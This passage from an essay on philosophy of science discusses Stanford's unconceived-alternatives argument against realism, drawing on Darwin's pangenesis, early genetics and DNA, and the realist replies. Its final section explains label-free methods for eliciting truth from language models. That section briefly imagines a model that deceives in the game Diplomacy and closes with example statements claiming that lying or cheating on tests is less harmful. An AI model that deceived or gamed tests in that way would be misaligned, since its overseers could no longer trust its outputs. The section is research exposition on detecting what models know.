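Stanford argues that Galton and the German biologist August Weismann, whose theories improved on Darwin's, also overlooked serious possibilities. Galton assumed that a germ is nearly sterile once it has developed into part of the body. He used this to explain why exceptionally gifted people often have ordinary children, arguing that the parent's body has used up most of the valuable germs. In modern genetics, the same gene can both help build a parent's body and be copied into the parent's eggs or sperm.

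Weismann went further than Galton and denied that offspring inherit any acquired characters. He held that a substance called the germ-plasm passes from one generation to the next, while the bodies that carry it die. He also thought that this substance is divided among the cells of a growing embryo, so that each body cell receives only the part it needs. In fact, nearly every cell receives a full set of genes and uses some of them. This possibility was less clearly unconceived, because the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries had proposed in 1889 that every cell nucleus contains all the hereditary particles of the species, most of them inactive.

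These cases fit Stanford's pattern fairly well, but three theories from one branch of biology cannot show that the pattern is typical of science. Biologists also had so little evidence about the hereditary material itself that many different theories could fit it equally well. Galton compared biologists who examine eggs under a microscope to people who watch mailbags through a post office window and cannot read the letters. It is unsurprising that biologists missed some of the possible theories, and their failure gives less reason to expect equally good rivals to a theory that has survived many precise tests.

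### Romanes's testimony

A statement by Romanes seems to contradict Stanford's account of Darwin. Romanes wrote that he had long conversations with Darwin in 1874 about whether offspring inherit acquired characters, then spent more than five years on experiments under Darwin's guidance. All of them failed, so he never published them. He mentioned them to show that Darwin already had the continuity of the germ-plasm in mind "as a logically possible alternative" to pangenesis and wanted experiments to rule it out.

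Romanes's account calls for caution because he wrote it almost twenty years later, when every biologist knew Weismann's theory, and he wanted to show that Weismann had not been the first to raise the question. His experiments also tested only whether offspring inherit acquired characters. Darwin could have wondered whether they do without having another theory of how heredity works. If he had no other theory, that would explain why he found Galton's so puzzling in 1875, a year after these conversations.

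But Romanes may have been right that Darwin considered the alternative. In that case Darwin made a ranking error, because the better theory was in his lot and he placed it too low. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* argues that Stanford's new induction cannot use a discarded theory as evidence if someone had already thought of its successor. Critics of realism who want to count those failures too need a broader argument than Stanford's.

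Galton had also published his view before the essay that confused Darwin. In an 1872 paper quoted by Pearson, only four years after Darwin published pangenesis, he warned against "the fallacy of reckoning inheritance in the usual way, from parents to offspring". He thought the real connection runs between the hereditary elements from which parent and child develop. Stanford can reply that Darwin needed the alternative when he adopted pangenesis, several years before Romanes's conversations. This seems to me the more natural reading of the evidence, though it depends on one man's state of mind.

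### Critics who withheld belief

Novick and Scholl agree with Stanford that Darwin failed to take unconceived alternatives seriously, but they point out that other biologists did not share his belief in pangenesis.

The English critic George Henry Lewes wrote in 1868 that pangenesis surpassed all previous attempts to group the facts of heredity together, but he refused to believe it because "all its elements are inferences". The only evidence that gemmules exist, and that they can circulate without decomposing and multiply by dividing, was that these assumptions would explain heredity. Lewes contrasted this with natural selection, where naturalists could observe that animals vary and that many die young, so Darwin had to infer only that selection was responsible for most of the changes in the history of life.

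The Italian botanist Federico Delpino made the same complaint. Darwin had defended the idea that gemmules multiply by comparing them to bacteria, and Delpino objected that bacteria are alive and gemmules are not. He listed the existence of gemmules, their two kinds of affinity and their multiplication as four separate unknowns. Delpino, unlike Lewes, believed in a special vital force, so their agreement did not come from a shared view of life. Darwin called Delpino's critique the best he had seen.

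Two critics are a small sample of nineteenth-century biologists, although Darwin's remark about a stillborn theory suggests that their reaction was common. Their doubts do not show that either of them had thought of a common-cause theory, so they do not undermine Stanford's claim that biologists missed that alternative. But Lewes avoided a false belief without thinking of the true theory, by declining to believe a theory just because of what it would explain.

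### True causes

Novick and Scholl argue that Lewes and Delpino were applying an old standard, which philosophers call by the Latin name *vera causa*, or "true cause". It goes back to Newton and was influential in nineteenth-century science. A scientist who wants to meet it has to show three things:

- Existence: the proposed cause is real.
- Competence: it is able to produce the effect.
- Responsibility: it did produce the effect in the case at hand.

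Under this standard, scientists may use inference to the best explanation (IBE) to establish that a cause is responsible for an effect, but they need other evidence that the cause exists and is competent to produce it. The householder meets the standard when she blames a burglar, because she already knows that burglars exist and can break locks. Leverrier did not meet it when he inferred the existence of Neptune and Vulcan. He should have waited until someone saw each planet. He would then have accepted Neptune slightly later and never accepted Vulcan.

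Novick and Scholl recognise that withholding belief is not enough to defend realism. They also have to show that biologists later found a better way to establish existence and competence, so they turn to twentieth-century genetics.

Breeding experiments provided the first evidence. The geneticist Arend Hagedoorn described a cross between long-haired white rabbits and short-haired coloured ones. All the offspring had short, coloured hair. Breeders then mated them with long-haired white rabbits, and about a quarter of the young had each of the four combinations of hair length and colour. If a single factor had controlled both traits, all the young would have been either long-haired and white or short-haired and coloured. Hagedoorn concluded that rabbits inherit separate factors for hair length and colour. He could not say what these factors were made of or where they were.

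Several biologists suspected that the factors were on the chromosomes, threadlike structures in the cell nucleus. In 1903 Walter Sutton showed that this would explain many of the known patterns of inheritance. Thomas Hunt Morgan, the leading American geneticist, was still not convinced, and even in 1915 he allowed that others might reasonably disagree.

His student Calvin Bridges supplied the decisive evidence from fruit flies. Females normally have two X chromosomes, and males have an X and a Y. When a white-eyed female mates with a red-eyed male, the daughters usually have red eyes and the sons white. But a few daughters have white eyes and a few sons have red. Bridges proposed that the mother's X chromosomes sometimes fail to separate, so that an egg receives both or neither. An egg with both would become a white-eyed daughter if fertilised by a sperm carrying a Y, and an egg with neither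 would become a red-eyed son if fertilised by a sperm carrying an X.

Bridges then examined the unusual daughters' cells under a microscope and found that they did have two X chromosomes and a Y. The unusual flies had the same parents as the ordinary ones and differed only in where their X chromosomes came from, which ruled out some other part of the cell as the cause of eye colour. Novick and Scholl think geneticists found the work so convincing because of this comparison, rather than because the theory could explain one more fact.

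Bridges wrote that his evidence "leaves no escape from the conclusion" that the X chromosomes carry these genes, almost exactly what Thomson had said about cathode rays. He was still reasoning by a kind of elimination, but his comparison, like Perrin's test for outside causes of Brownian motion, ruled out a whole class of rivals at once, including ones nobody had thought of. A cause that was the same in both groups of flies could not explain the difference between them, so any remaining rival had to involve something that travels with the X chromosome.

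### The case for DNA

Chromosomes contain both protein and DNA, and most researchers expected genes to be made of protein. In 1928 the British pathologist Frederick Griffith injected mice with live, harmless pneumonia bacteria and dead bacteria of a dangerous type. Some of the harmless bacteria turned into the dangerous type, and their descendants stayed that way. Griffith guessed that a protein had passed from the dead bacteria to the live ones. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues reported that DNA from the dangerous type could produce the change by itself.

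Sceptics suspected that a little protein had contaminated the DNA. The biologist Daniel Mazia favoured DNA by 1952, but he anticipated Stanford's worry when he warned that so little was known about the chemistry of the nucleus that biologists were "scarcely in a position to formulate the alternatives".

Avery's group responded in 1946 by showing that an enzyme that destroys DNA but not protein also stopped the extract from transforming bacteria. Later extracts contained at most 0.02% protein and still worked. At a meeting in 1954, a critic named Cooper suggested that the remaining protein might be the real cause and that the DNA merely protected it. The enzyme would then stop the transformation by leaving the protein exposed. Rollin Hotchkiss, from Avery's laboratory, answered that one could raise the same doubt about almost any established result in biochemistry. Another biologist, Sol Spiegelman,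 suggested using radioactive tracers to detect the protein and remove it more thoroughly.

Novick and Scholl admit that unconceived alternatives had not disappeared, but argue that they had become manageable. Any remaining alternative had to involve a contaminant or an unknown step between the DNA and its effect. Researchers know how to search for contaminants, and an unknown intermediate step would not be a rival explanation, because DNA would still be causing the change. They add that the extracts would keep transforming bacteria even if nobody could ever imagine how.

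That last point is true of the extracts, but biologists wanted to know whether the DNA in them was the cause. If Cooper had been right, the extracts would have behaved the same way and the claim about DNA would have been false. The experiments made that claim very probable by steadily narrowing what else the cause could be, but the case for it still depended on which alternatives people had considered.

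Claims about responsibility are much less protected. Avery's experiments showed that DNA can produce some inherited traits, a result that has lasted. Biologists also presumed for some time that DNA was the only basis of heredity, but recent work suggests that chemical marks affecting how cells use their genes also account for some inheritance. Novick and Scholl expect general claims of this kind to keep changing, because scientists may always discover another cause of the same effect.

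This leaves several of the claims on Stanford's list vulnerable to his argument. Chemists might show that self-replicating molecules can form in a chemical soup, and so establish that they exist and are capable of starting life. But nobody can repeat the origin of life with and without them, as Bridges could compare flies with and without their mothers' X chromosomes. To conclude that life on Earth began this way, scientists would still have to rule out the other ways it could have begun.

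## Whether the historical record tells against present theories

Stanford infers from the oversights of Darwin, Galton and Weismann that scientists today have probably missed serious rivals to their own theories too. But biologists now have better methods and many more colleagues than Darwin did, and some of their theories have survived a century of research. Whether these changes weaken the argument depends on whether they make scientists better at thinking of rivals, or only better at testing the theories they already have.

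### Whether unconceived rivals add anything

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, accepts that scientists usually fail to think of the theories that will replace their own. He denies that this gives realists a new problem, because they already had to answer the pessimistic induction, the older argument that present theories are probably false because successful past theories were. Many realists answer that parts of the old theories were right and survive in the new ones. If realists can tell in advance which parts will survive, they can believe those parts now, even if future scientists replace the rest with something nobody has yet imagined. Chakravartty calls Stanford's argument "something of a novel red herring" because the same answer would deal with it.

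Fresnel's wave theory of light is the usual example. Fresnel believed that light travels through an ether, which physicists later abandoned, but his equations for how much light a surface reflects survive in Maxwell's theory. Stanford calls this a "pyrrhic" victory for realists because they can pick out the surviving parts only with hindsight. If they cannot tell which parts of today's theories will last, they do not know which parts to believe.

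Chakravartty offers a test that scientists can apply in advance. They should believe in a property when they understand its effects well enough to use it to manipulate things systematically. Physicists from Thomson to Bohr disagreed about what electrons are, but they all believed in negative charge, and their experiments depended on controlling things that have it. Nobody could control gemmules or stirps in this way, so Chakravartty thinks no careful realist would have been committed to the theories in Stanford's main examples.

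This test is harder to apply to some older cases. Chemists who believed in phlogiston could turn a metal into a powdery calx by heating it, and recover the metal by heating the calx with charcoal. They thought they were driving phlogiston out and putting it back, and they did control the process, even though phlogiston does not exist. Chakravartty treats belief as a matter of degree, so he could reply that physicists have far more control over charge, but someone would still have to decide how much control is enough.

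Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*, answers that many realists do not rely on surviving parts. Lipton, for example, compared theories to organisms under natural selection. If scientists keep discarding unfit theories, one would expect a long list of discarded theories, and the survivors may well be fit. Magnus points out that natural selection can act only on variants that have arisen, and scientists can choose only among theories that somebody has thought of. Lipton's comparison may therefore answer the pessimistic induction but not Stanford's argument.

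Magnus also thinks that unconceived alternatives explain the failures behind the pessimistic induction, and that scientists accepted false theories because they had not thought of better ones. He gives two reasons to expect such oversights even without looking at history. People can consider only a handful of possibilities, and, as Thomas Kuhn argued, scientific communities make progress by sharing a framework they do not constantly question. They would get very little done if they had to survey every alternative first.

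He is less convincing when he says that Stanford's argument has a sounder statistical basis because historians can count past scientists but have no clear way to count past theories. Thousands of physicists accepted Newton's mechanics without thinking of relativity. They all missed the same theory, for much the same reasons, so their failures are closer to one case than to thousands.

If Chakravartty's test works, it protects some beliefs from both arguments. Realists who defend present theories as better than past ones must also show that scientists have become better at finding or excluding rivals.

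### Better methods

In *Are Unconceived Alternatives a Problem for Scientific Realism?*, Michael Devitt (2009), another defender of realism, calls Stanford's argument the most powerful challenge to realism but thinks that realists can meet it. In a later passage that Muntean (2022) quotes in *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"*, Devitt writes that there has been "a steady improvement in the methodology of science" over recent centuries, helped by new technology. Scientists developed and tested their present theories with better methods, so the failure of older theories is a poor guide to how the present ones will fare.

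Devitt also has less to defend than some realists. In *Realism/Anti-Realism*, he defines scientific realism as the view that most of the unobservable entities essential to well-established theories exist. This definition leaves out speculation at the frontiers of science and does not require theories to be right about what the entities are like. A new theory that kept genes but changed the account of how they work would not threaten realism in this sense.

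But better methods of testing do not automatically help anyone think of new theories. Improved telescopes and calculations showed that Mercury's orbit was anomalous, but they did not lead Leverrier to general relativity. Devitt needs methods that either uncover rivals or rule them out before anyone has thought of them. Some modern methods, such as Bridges's comparison of fruit flies and randomised trials in medicine, do rule out whole classes of unconceived rivals. Devitt's argument is therefore strongest in fields where researchers can run controlled comparisons, and much weaker for theories about the origin of life.

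*Method and Continuity in Science* turns Devitt's appeal to methods against him in its "Argument from Unconceived Methods". Scientists have kept inventing new methods, so they will probably invent more, and some of these will produce data that no one can reconcile with present theories. The paper concludes that even our best theories may give way to radically different ones.

This is a fair warning, but new methods can also confirm old results. Geneticists since Bridges have learned to sequence DNA, which gave them many chances to prove him wrong about the X chromosome, but they found that he was right. The argument from new methods is most worrying for theories that go far beyond what scientists have been able to observe.

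### Whether the rivals were really tied

Magnus doubts that the rivals in Stanford's examples from physics were as well supported as the theories scientists accepted. In 1785, astronomers and physicists had observed only objects moving much slower than light. Special relativity and Newton's mechanics make practically the same predictions about such objects. Magnus argues that the two theories were still not equally well supported, because physicists in 1785 would reasonably have dismissed special relativity as a sceptical fantasy.

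Stanford holds that a theory is serious if a scientific community eventually accepts it. Magnus replies with a science-fiction story in which people discover that they have been living in a computer simulation. If we had such an experience, we would believe that we had been in a simulation all along. It does not follow that we should take the idea seriously today, because whether a possibility is serious depends on what people know at the time.

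This probably does show that which theories count as serious changes over time, but it does little to help realists. If physicists in 1785 would have dismissed relativity, they would have ranked it wrongly as well as failing to think of it, and they would still have believed a theory that turned out to be false. Realists need to add that standards of plausibility have become more reliable. Magnus notes that many of them do argue this, because they think better theories lead to better standards, which in turn lead to better theories.

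Sample (2015), in *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, reports two replies by Stanford to critics like Magnus. First, Stanford took his main cases from a short period in which biologists shared most of their assumptions, so the standards changed little between Darwin and Galton. Second, if the culture of their time did prevent past scientists from thinking of certain theories, ours may be doing the same to us.

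Sample complains that Stanford never explains what kept Darwin from thinking of the common-cause view. The obstacle could have been a quirk of Darwin's that his colleagues did not share.

### Communities and individuals

Galton's 1872 paper shows that the scientific community had found an alternative that its most famous member missed. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber argued in 2008 that Stanford's evidence is mainly about individuals, and that a community may be good at finding alternatives even if none of its members is. Stanford's *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015) quotes Godfrey-Smith's claim that "community size and information flow are significant disanalogies" between earlier science and ours.

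A larger scientific community can be much more likely to think of a rival hypothesis. Suppose that a rival exists and each scientist has a 1% chance of thinking of it. If they search independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 10% for ten scientists and about 95% for 300. But scientists who took similar courses and read the same journals do not search independently. If there is a 50% chance that their shared training prevents all of them from thinking of the rival, the community's chance of finding it stays below 50%, however many scientists it has.

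Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, grants that individual scientists are bad at noticing serious rivals but denies that this shows there are usually rivals to notice. Similarly, people's failure to detect tigers reliably does not show that there are probably always tigers. Stanford had suggested that the range of serious theories appears to be unbounded, so even a large community with plenty of time could never exhaust it. Ruhmkorff replies that Stanford's historical cases do not support this because they are a biased sample.

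Stanford's main cases are all theories that biologists later discarded. When scientists discard a theory, they usually replace it with one that nobody had thought of when they first accepted the old one. A historian who studies only discarded theories will therefore find an unconceived alternative nearly every time, even if most accepted theories have none. The theories of Darwin, Galton and Weismann are also rival explanations of the same facts, so at most one could have been right. Ruhmkorff thinks this reduces the effective sample to one case.

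A fair sample would include theories that scientists still accept. Nobody can say whether those theories have unconceived rivals, since Stanford cannot produce any and realists cannot assume that there are none.

Ruhmkorff adds that past failures can count in favour of present theories if there are few serious possibilities. Suppose that a field has exactly five serious theories, one of which is true, and that all five are equally probable at first. Once scientists have refuted three, the probability of each remaining theory rises from one fifth to one half. If the field had a thousand serious theories, refuting three would barely raise the probability of each of the others above one in a thousand. Scientists cannot tell from the failures alone how many serious theories their field has.

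Ruhmkorff does not think this vindicates realism. Anyone who comes to believe a theory by eliminating its competitors still needs a reason to think that unconceived rivals are unlikely, and he says realists have not given one. Van Fraassen had asked for such a reason without appealing to history.

### Whether science has become more conservative

Stanford agrees that scientific communities are now larger, better connected and better funded. He argues that they have nevertheless become worse at producing radically new theories, because scientists have less freedom and less incentive to pursue them.

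Until the middle of the nineteenth century, most scientists were amateurs who lived on their own money or a patron's, so they could work on eccentric ideas without risking their income. Professional scientists need their colleagues' good opinion to keep their jobs. After the Second World War, governments began to fund academic research through grants for specific projects, and scientists had to persuade a panel of established researchers before they could begin. The physicist Luis Alvarez said that no such panel would have approved the large bubble chamber he built to detect particles. Young researchers on today's big projects also work under senior ones for longer, and Kuhn thought that newcomers to a field were the most likely to overturn its framework.

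Stanford supports this history with several kinds of evidence:

- In a 1977 experiment, referees gave higher marks to the methods of a manuscript when its conclusions agreed with their own theoretical views.
- In a study from 2000, reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above invented studies of unorthodox ones, although the evidence was equally strong.
- In a survey of applicants to the US National Science Foundation, two-thirds agreed that it was unlikely to fund risky exploratory research.
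- At the US National Institutes of Health, researchers under 40 received more than half of the competitive research grants in 1980 but less than 17% in 2003.

He also questions whether Godfrey-Smith's "information flow" is an advantage. In Kevin Zollman's mathematical models of scientific communities, researchers who share more information agree sooner but are also more likely to settle on a mistaken view, because they drop alternatives too quickly.

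The experiments are good evidence that reviewers favour familiar ideas, but weaker evidence that science has become more conservative, since there are no such experiments from the Victorian period for comparison. The grant figures begin in 1980 and cover only biomedical research. Darwin is also an awkward example for Stanford. He was a gentleman amateur with all the freedom that Stanford describes, yet he missed the common-cause view, so independence from colleagues evidently does not ensure that a scientist will think of the alternatives.

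Stanford admits that these changes are hard to weigh against the benefits of larger and more diverse communities, but he concludes that today's scientists are more vulnerable to the problem than their predecessors. He does not need a conclusion this strong, because a modest improvement would not be enough for realists, who have to show that scientific communities now leave few serious rivals undiscovered.

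### The chance that a theory has no rival

Magnus thinks it is a mistake to seek one verdict on all of present science. Stanford's argument applies only when scientists accepted a theory by elimination and had no good reason to think they had considered every serious possibility. Magnus denies that every claim Stanford lists as doubtful meets these conditions. Observations during eclipses confirm that the sun's gravity bends starlight, and the sun is a typical star, so astronomers can infer that other stars do the same without eliminating rival theories. But he thinks even realists should be cautious about dark energy.

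Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, also wants to separate safer theories from riskier ones. He argues that the absence of known rivals to a theory supports the claim that it has none only if scientists would probably have found a rival had there been one. Similarly, failing to find an elephant in the kitchen is excellent evidence that there isn't one, because anyone who looked would have seen it, but failing to find a flea is much weaker evidence that there are no fleas.

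For a large set of accepted theories, Dellsén defines plausibility (*p*) as the share that have no equally supported serious rival, known or unknown, and sensitivity (*s*) as the chance that scientists have found such a rival to a theory that has one.

Suppose there are 1,000 theories and *p* is 0.2, so 200 have no rival and 800 have at least one. If *s* is 0.9, scientists have found rivals to 720 of the 800 and missed those to the other 80. That leaves 280 theories without a known rival, including the 200 that have none. The chance that a theory without a known rival has no rival at all is therefore 200 in 280, or about 0.71. If *s* is only 0.3, scientists have found rivals to 240 theories and missed those to 560, so the chance is 200 in 760, or about 0.26.

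In general, a share *p* of the theories have no rival, and nobody can find a rival that does not exist. A further share (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) have rivals that scientists have missed. The chance that a theory without a known rival has none at all is therefore

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)).

Dividing the top and bottom by *p* gives Dellsén's formula:

1 ÷ (1 + (1 − *s*)(1/*p* − 1)).

The result depends heavily on both numbers:

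| Share of theories without rivals | *s* = 0.3 | *s* = 0.6 | *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| *p* = 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Realists often say that successful theories are unlikely to have equally good rivals, or in other words that *p* is high. Dellsén avoids this assumption because Stanford disputes it. He argues instead that a high enough *s* can make up for a low *p*.

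He suggests four indicators of *s*:

- Domain: rivals are harder to imagine in fields far from everyday experience, such as cosmology and particle physics.
- Openness: scientists who are willing to consider new approaches are more likely to find a rival. Dellsén calls this anti-dogmatism.
- Community: a larger and better-trained group of scientists is more likely to include someone who finds a rival.
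- Time: the longer scientists have worked with a theory, the more chances they have had to find a rival.

Dellsén uses these indicators to compare Stanford's cases with current theories. Biologists proposed and rejected the theories of Darwin, Galton and Weismann within about three decades, at a time when some branches of biology had only one specialist. Mendelian genetics has lasted for more than a century, in a field that has grown enormously. Fresnel's ether theory was about four decades old when Maxwell proposed a rival, while the photon theory of light dates from 1905 and has had far more physicists working on it. The old and current theories in each comparison cover the same domain, and Dellsén sees no reason to think that scientists have become more dogmatic. Since the current theories have lasted longer and more scientists have worked on them, he concludes that they have a higher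 *s* than the theories they replaced.

If the grant system discourages unorthodox research, as Stanford claims, then science has become less open, and the growth of the scientific community counts for less than it seems. Dellsén cites a 2002 study in which about 90% of scientists agreed that researchers should consider new ideas that challenge their own work. But scientists can sincerely endorse this principle and still turn down a colleague's unorthodox proposal.

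Newton's mechanics is a harder case for Dellsén, because it had an unconceived rival even after about two centuries of wide acceptance. He replies that a high *s* makes unconceived rivals unlikely, not impossible, and that such cases seem to be rare. They may be rare partly because few theories have been around long enough to provide a test. Most theories that scientists have accepted for a century are still accepted, and nobody knows how many of those have unconceived rivals.

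The same difficulty prevents anyone from measuring *s* directly. Calculating it would require dividing the number of theories with known rivals by the number with any rivals, including those nobody has found. Historians can count some of the rivals that earlier scientists missed, but only after later scientists have discovered them. There is also no agreed way to combine the four indicators into a single number, and Dellsén does not try. He claims only that they show which of two theories has the higher *s*. That is enough to weaken an inference from old theories to new ones, just as a rising barometer weakens the inference from three days of rain to rain today.

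Showing that *s* has risen is not enough to justify believing the new theories. If *p* is 0.2, doubling *s* from 0.3 to 0.6 would raise the chance that a theory has no rival only from 0.26 to 0.38. That chance passes one half only when *s* is above 0.75, and a comparison with the nineteenth century cannot show whether *s* is that high today.

A theory without an equally supported rival may still be improbable, just as the best horse in van Fraassen's race may be unlikely to win. Dellsén acknowledges he has not given a positive argument for realism. He thinks the case for any particular theory must come from the evidence scientists cite for it.

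Muntean's own proposal concerns *p* rather than *s*. Scientists often expect two theories to fit together eventually into a single account. Muntean argues that they can then exclude any rival to one theory that conflicts with the evidence bearing on the other, even one nobody has thought of. For example, a new theory of heredity would have to agree with what chemists have observed. This reduces the number of possible rivals but does not show how many are left.

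Spelda and Stritecky, in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?*, propose that scientists raise *s* by using machine learning to explore the space of alternatives, and so strengthen the case for realism. How much this would help depends on whether the machines miss the same theories people do. A program trained only on existing theories might share the blind spots of the scientists who proposed them, in which case running more copies of it would be like adding more scientists with the same training.

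### The no-alternatives argument

The philosophers Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger treat the failure to find alternatives to a theory as evidence for it. Their paper *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015) is partly a response to string theory, which physicists have not been able to test directly. Many string theorists trust the theory because decades of searching have produced no satisfactory alternative.

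Dawid and his co-authors prove that this can be a legitimate reason for greater confidence. Their main assumptions are that:

- The more alternatives there are, the less likely it is that scientists would have found none.
- The more alternatives there are, the less likely the theory is to be empirically adequate.
- The failure to find alternatives bears on the theory's adequacy only through what it indicates about how many there are.
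- The number of alternatives is independent of how hard they are to find.

If these assumptions hold, and nobody is already certain how many alternatives there are, the failure to find any makes the theory more likely to be empirically adequate.

The proof does not establish how much more likely. Dellsén's formula illustrates the problem, although it concerns the absence of rivals rather than empirical adequacy. Whenever *s* is above zero, failing to find a rival raises the chance that there is none. But if *p* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.05, the chance rises only from 0.20 to 0.21. Scientists may have found no alternatives because there are none or because the problem is too hard for them, and the failure alone does not show which.

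Dawid's remedy is to look at the research field's record. If theories without known alternatives have usually passed later tests, scientists in that field are probably good at finding the alternatives that exist. Particle physicists can point to the Higgs boson, which many of them expected for decades before experiments detected it in 2012. Such a record is evidence, but it can mislead when scientists move to a new problem, as Leverrier's success with Neptune did when he predicted Vulcan.

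## How label-free methods choose among a language model's features

In science, people assemble the lot by thinking of hypotheses. Some methods for getting true answers from a language model, a program that learns to predict text, instead have a computer search a huge set of candidates and keep the one that fits together best. These methods are label-free, meaning that nobody supplies the correct answers (labels) to example questions.

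Training on labels works when people know the answers. When they don't, a model that learns to imitate human writing may repeat human misconceptions, and a model that learns to write what people rate highly may make mistakes the raters cannot detect (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*).

Language models can already judge some things more accurately than people. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five annotators which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators were right about 60% of the time, while a language model can reach about 80%. Training the model on the annotators' labels would teach it many of their mistakes.

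Labels also pose a problem in principle, because people can label what they believe to be true, but there is no well-defined way to label what a model knows, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. By "knowledge" they mean the information about the world that a model encodes, which may differ from what it writes. In an example they did not test, Burns and colleagues imagine a model that learns to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by deceiving one another. Some of the model's messages might be false, but researchers might still be able to tell which ones from its internal activity.

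### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. In GPT-J, one of the models Burns and colleagues studied, each list has 4,096 numbers.

A linear probe is a simple formula that turns one of these lists into a number between 0 and 1. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and squeezes the total into that range:

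p = σ(w·a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is the constant and σ is the squeezing function. The weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activations, so researchers often speak of finding a "truth direction".

If researchers have labels, they can adjust the weights until p is high for true statements and low for false ones. Burns and colleagues did this for comparison, and the resulting probes answered 83.7% of test questions correctly. The activations therefore carried a lot of information about which answers were right.

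A probe can detect many properties besides truth, such as whether a film review is positive or whether a character in the text agrees with a statement. A candidate feature is any yes/no property represented inside a model that a label-free method could pick out as "truth". Some candidates are salient features, which stand out in the model's internal activity whether or not they track truth.

Burns and colleagues search without labels by using contrast pairs, each made of one question with opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two texts is true, and researchers can write both without knowing which.

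### Contrast-consistent search

The method that Burns and colleagues built on these pairs is contrast-consistent search (CCS). It has five steps:

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair.
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations.
3. Work out the average activations for all the "Yes" texts and subtract them from each "Yes" text. Do the same for the "No" texts.
4. Adjust the probe's weights until its outputs for each pair, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", are as consistent and confident as possible.
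5. To answer a question, average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and answer "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

CCS includes the subtraction because the most obvious difference between the two texts is the final word, and a probe that detected "Yes" would be useless. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* points out that CCS removes this most salient difference and then relies on the implicit assumption that the next most salient one is knowledge.

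In the fourth step, the program minimises a quantity called the loss, averaged over all the pairs. For one pair, the loss is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term rewards consistency. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.8, "No" should have a probability of 0.2, and the term grows as their sum moves away from 1. A probe could satisfy this term by always giving 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by requiring one of the two numbers to be close to zero. The second term isn't enough by itself either, because a probe could satisfy it by giving 0 to both texts. With both terms, a probe that ignores the question does best by always giving 0.4, for a loss of 0.2.

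Suppose that each question comes with a character's opinion about the answer. One candidate feature is whether an answer is true, and another is whether the character agrees with it. On one pair, the two might score as follows:

| Candidate feature | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is true | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 | 0.0250 |
| The character agrees | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

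The character's opinion has a fiftieth of the loss that truth has, so CCS will select the opinion if the other pairs are similar. This could easily happen, because the text states the character's opinion outright, while the model has to work out whether the answer is true.

Both features give "Yes" on this pair, and they disagree only on questions that the character gets wrong. Those questions do not raise the loss of the character's opinion, because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged. The loss depends on how neatly a probe separates the two answers, not on which answer is right. Farquhar and colleagues later proved that any yes/no property of the questions can achieve the lowest possible loss.

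A probe that detects falsehood has the same loss as one that detects truth. Burns and colleagues used the labels of their test questions to decide which of the two each probe detected, reporting whichever reading was more accurate. They suggest that "and" statements could settle this without labels. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" produces a false statement, so the group that contains these combined statements should be the false one.

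The original tests of CCS covered ten sets of questions on subjects such as film reviews, news topics and common sense. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for their bias toward particular answers. But part of CCS's accuracy can be achieved without training a probe. Roger (2023), in *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, showed that even probes with random weights score well above 50%, partly because researchers can reverse any probe that is wrong more often than right.

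In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model's own answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that a probe can find correct answers that a model does not give. It is weaker evidence about lying, because putting correctly answered questions first had a similar effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

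A cruder method was right 70.1% of the time, nearly as often as CCS. It takes the difference between the two lists of activations in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most, without using the loss. Burns and colleagues conclude that truth is often a salient feature. The result also suggests that the logical rules in the loss contribute little, and that CCS mostly finds whatever is salient.

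### Internal coherence maximization

Wen and colleagues developed internal coherence maximization (ICM), which chooses among sets of labels rather than among directions. It starts with unlabelled statements, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and looks for the true or false labels that make the most sense together. It uses the model's predictions, not its activations.

ICM scores each labelling partly by its mutual predictability. The program hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled statements, and records the probability the model gives the hidden label. It does this for every label and adds the logarithms of the probabilities. With four labels, the total is −0.42 if each has a probability of 0.9, and −2.04, which is worse, if each has a probability of 0.6.

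Marking every statement "true" would also make the labels easy to predict. ICM therefore subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as correct. The full score is

α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions,

where α sets how much weight predictability gets.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with an example that comes to this:

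- Lying is less harmful than honesty.
- Honesty is less harmful than lying.
- Cheating on a program's tests is less harmful than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is less harmful than cheating on a program's tests.

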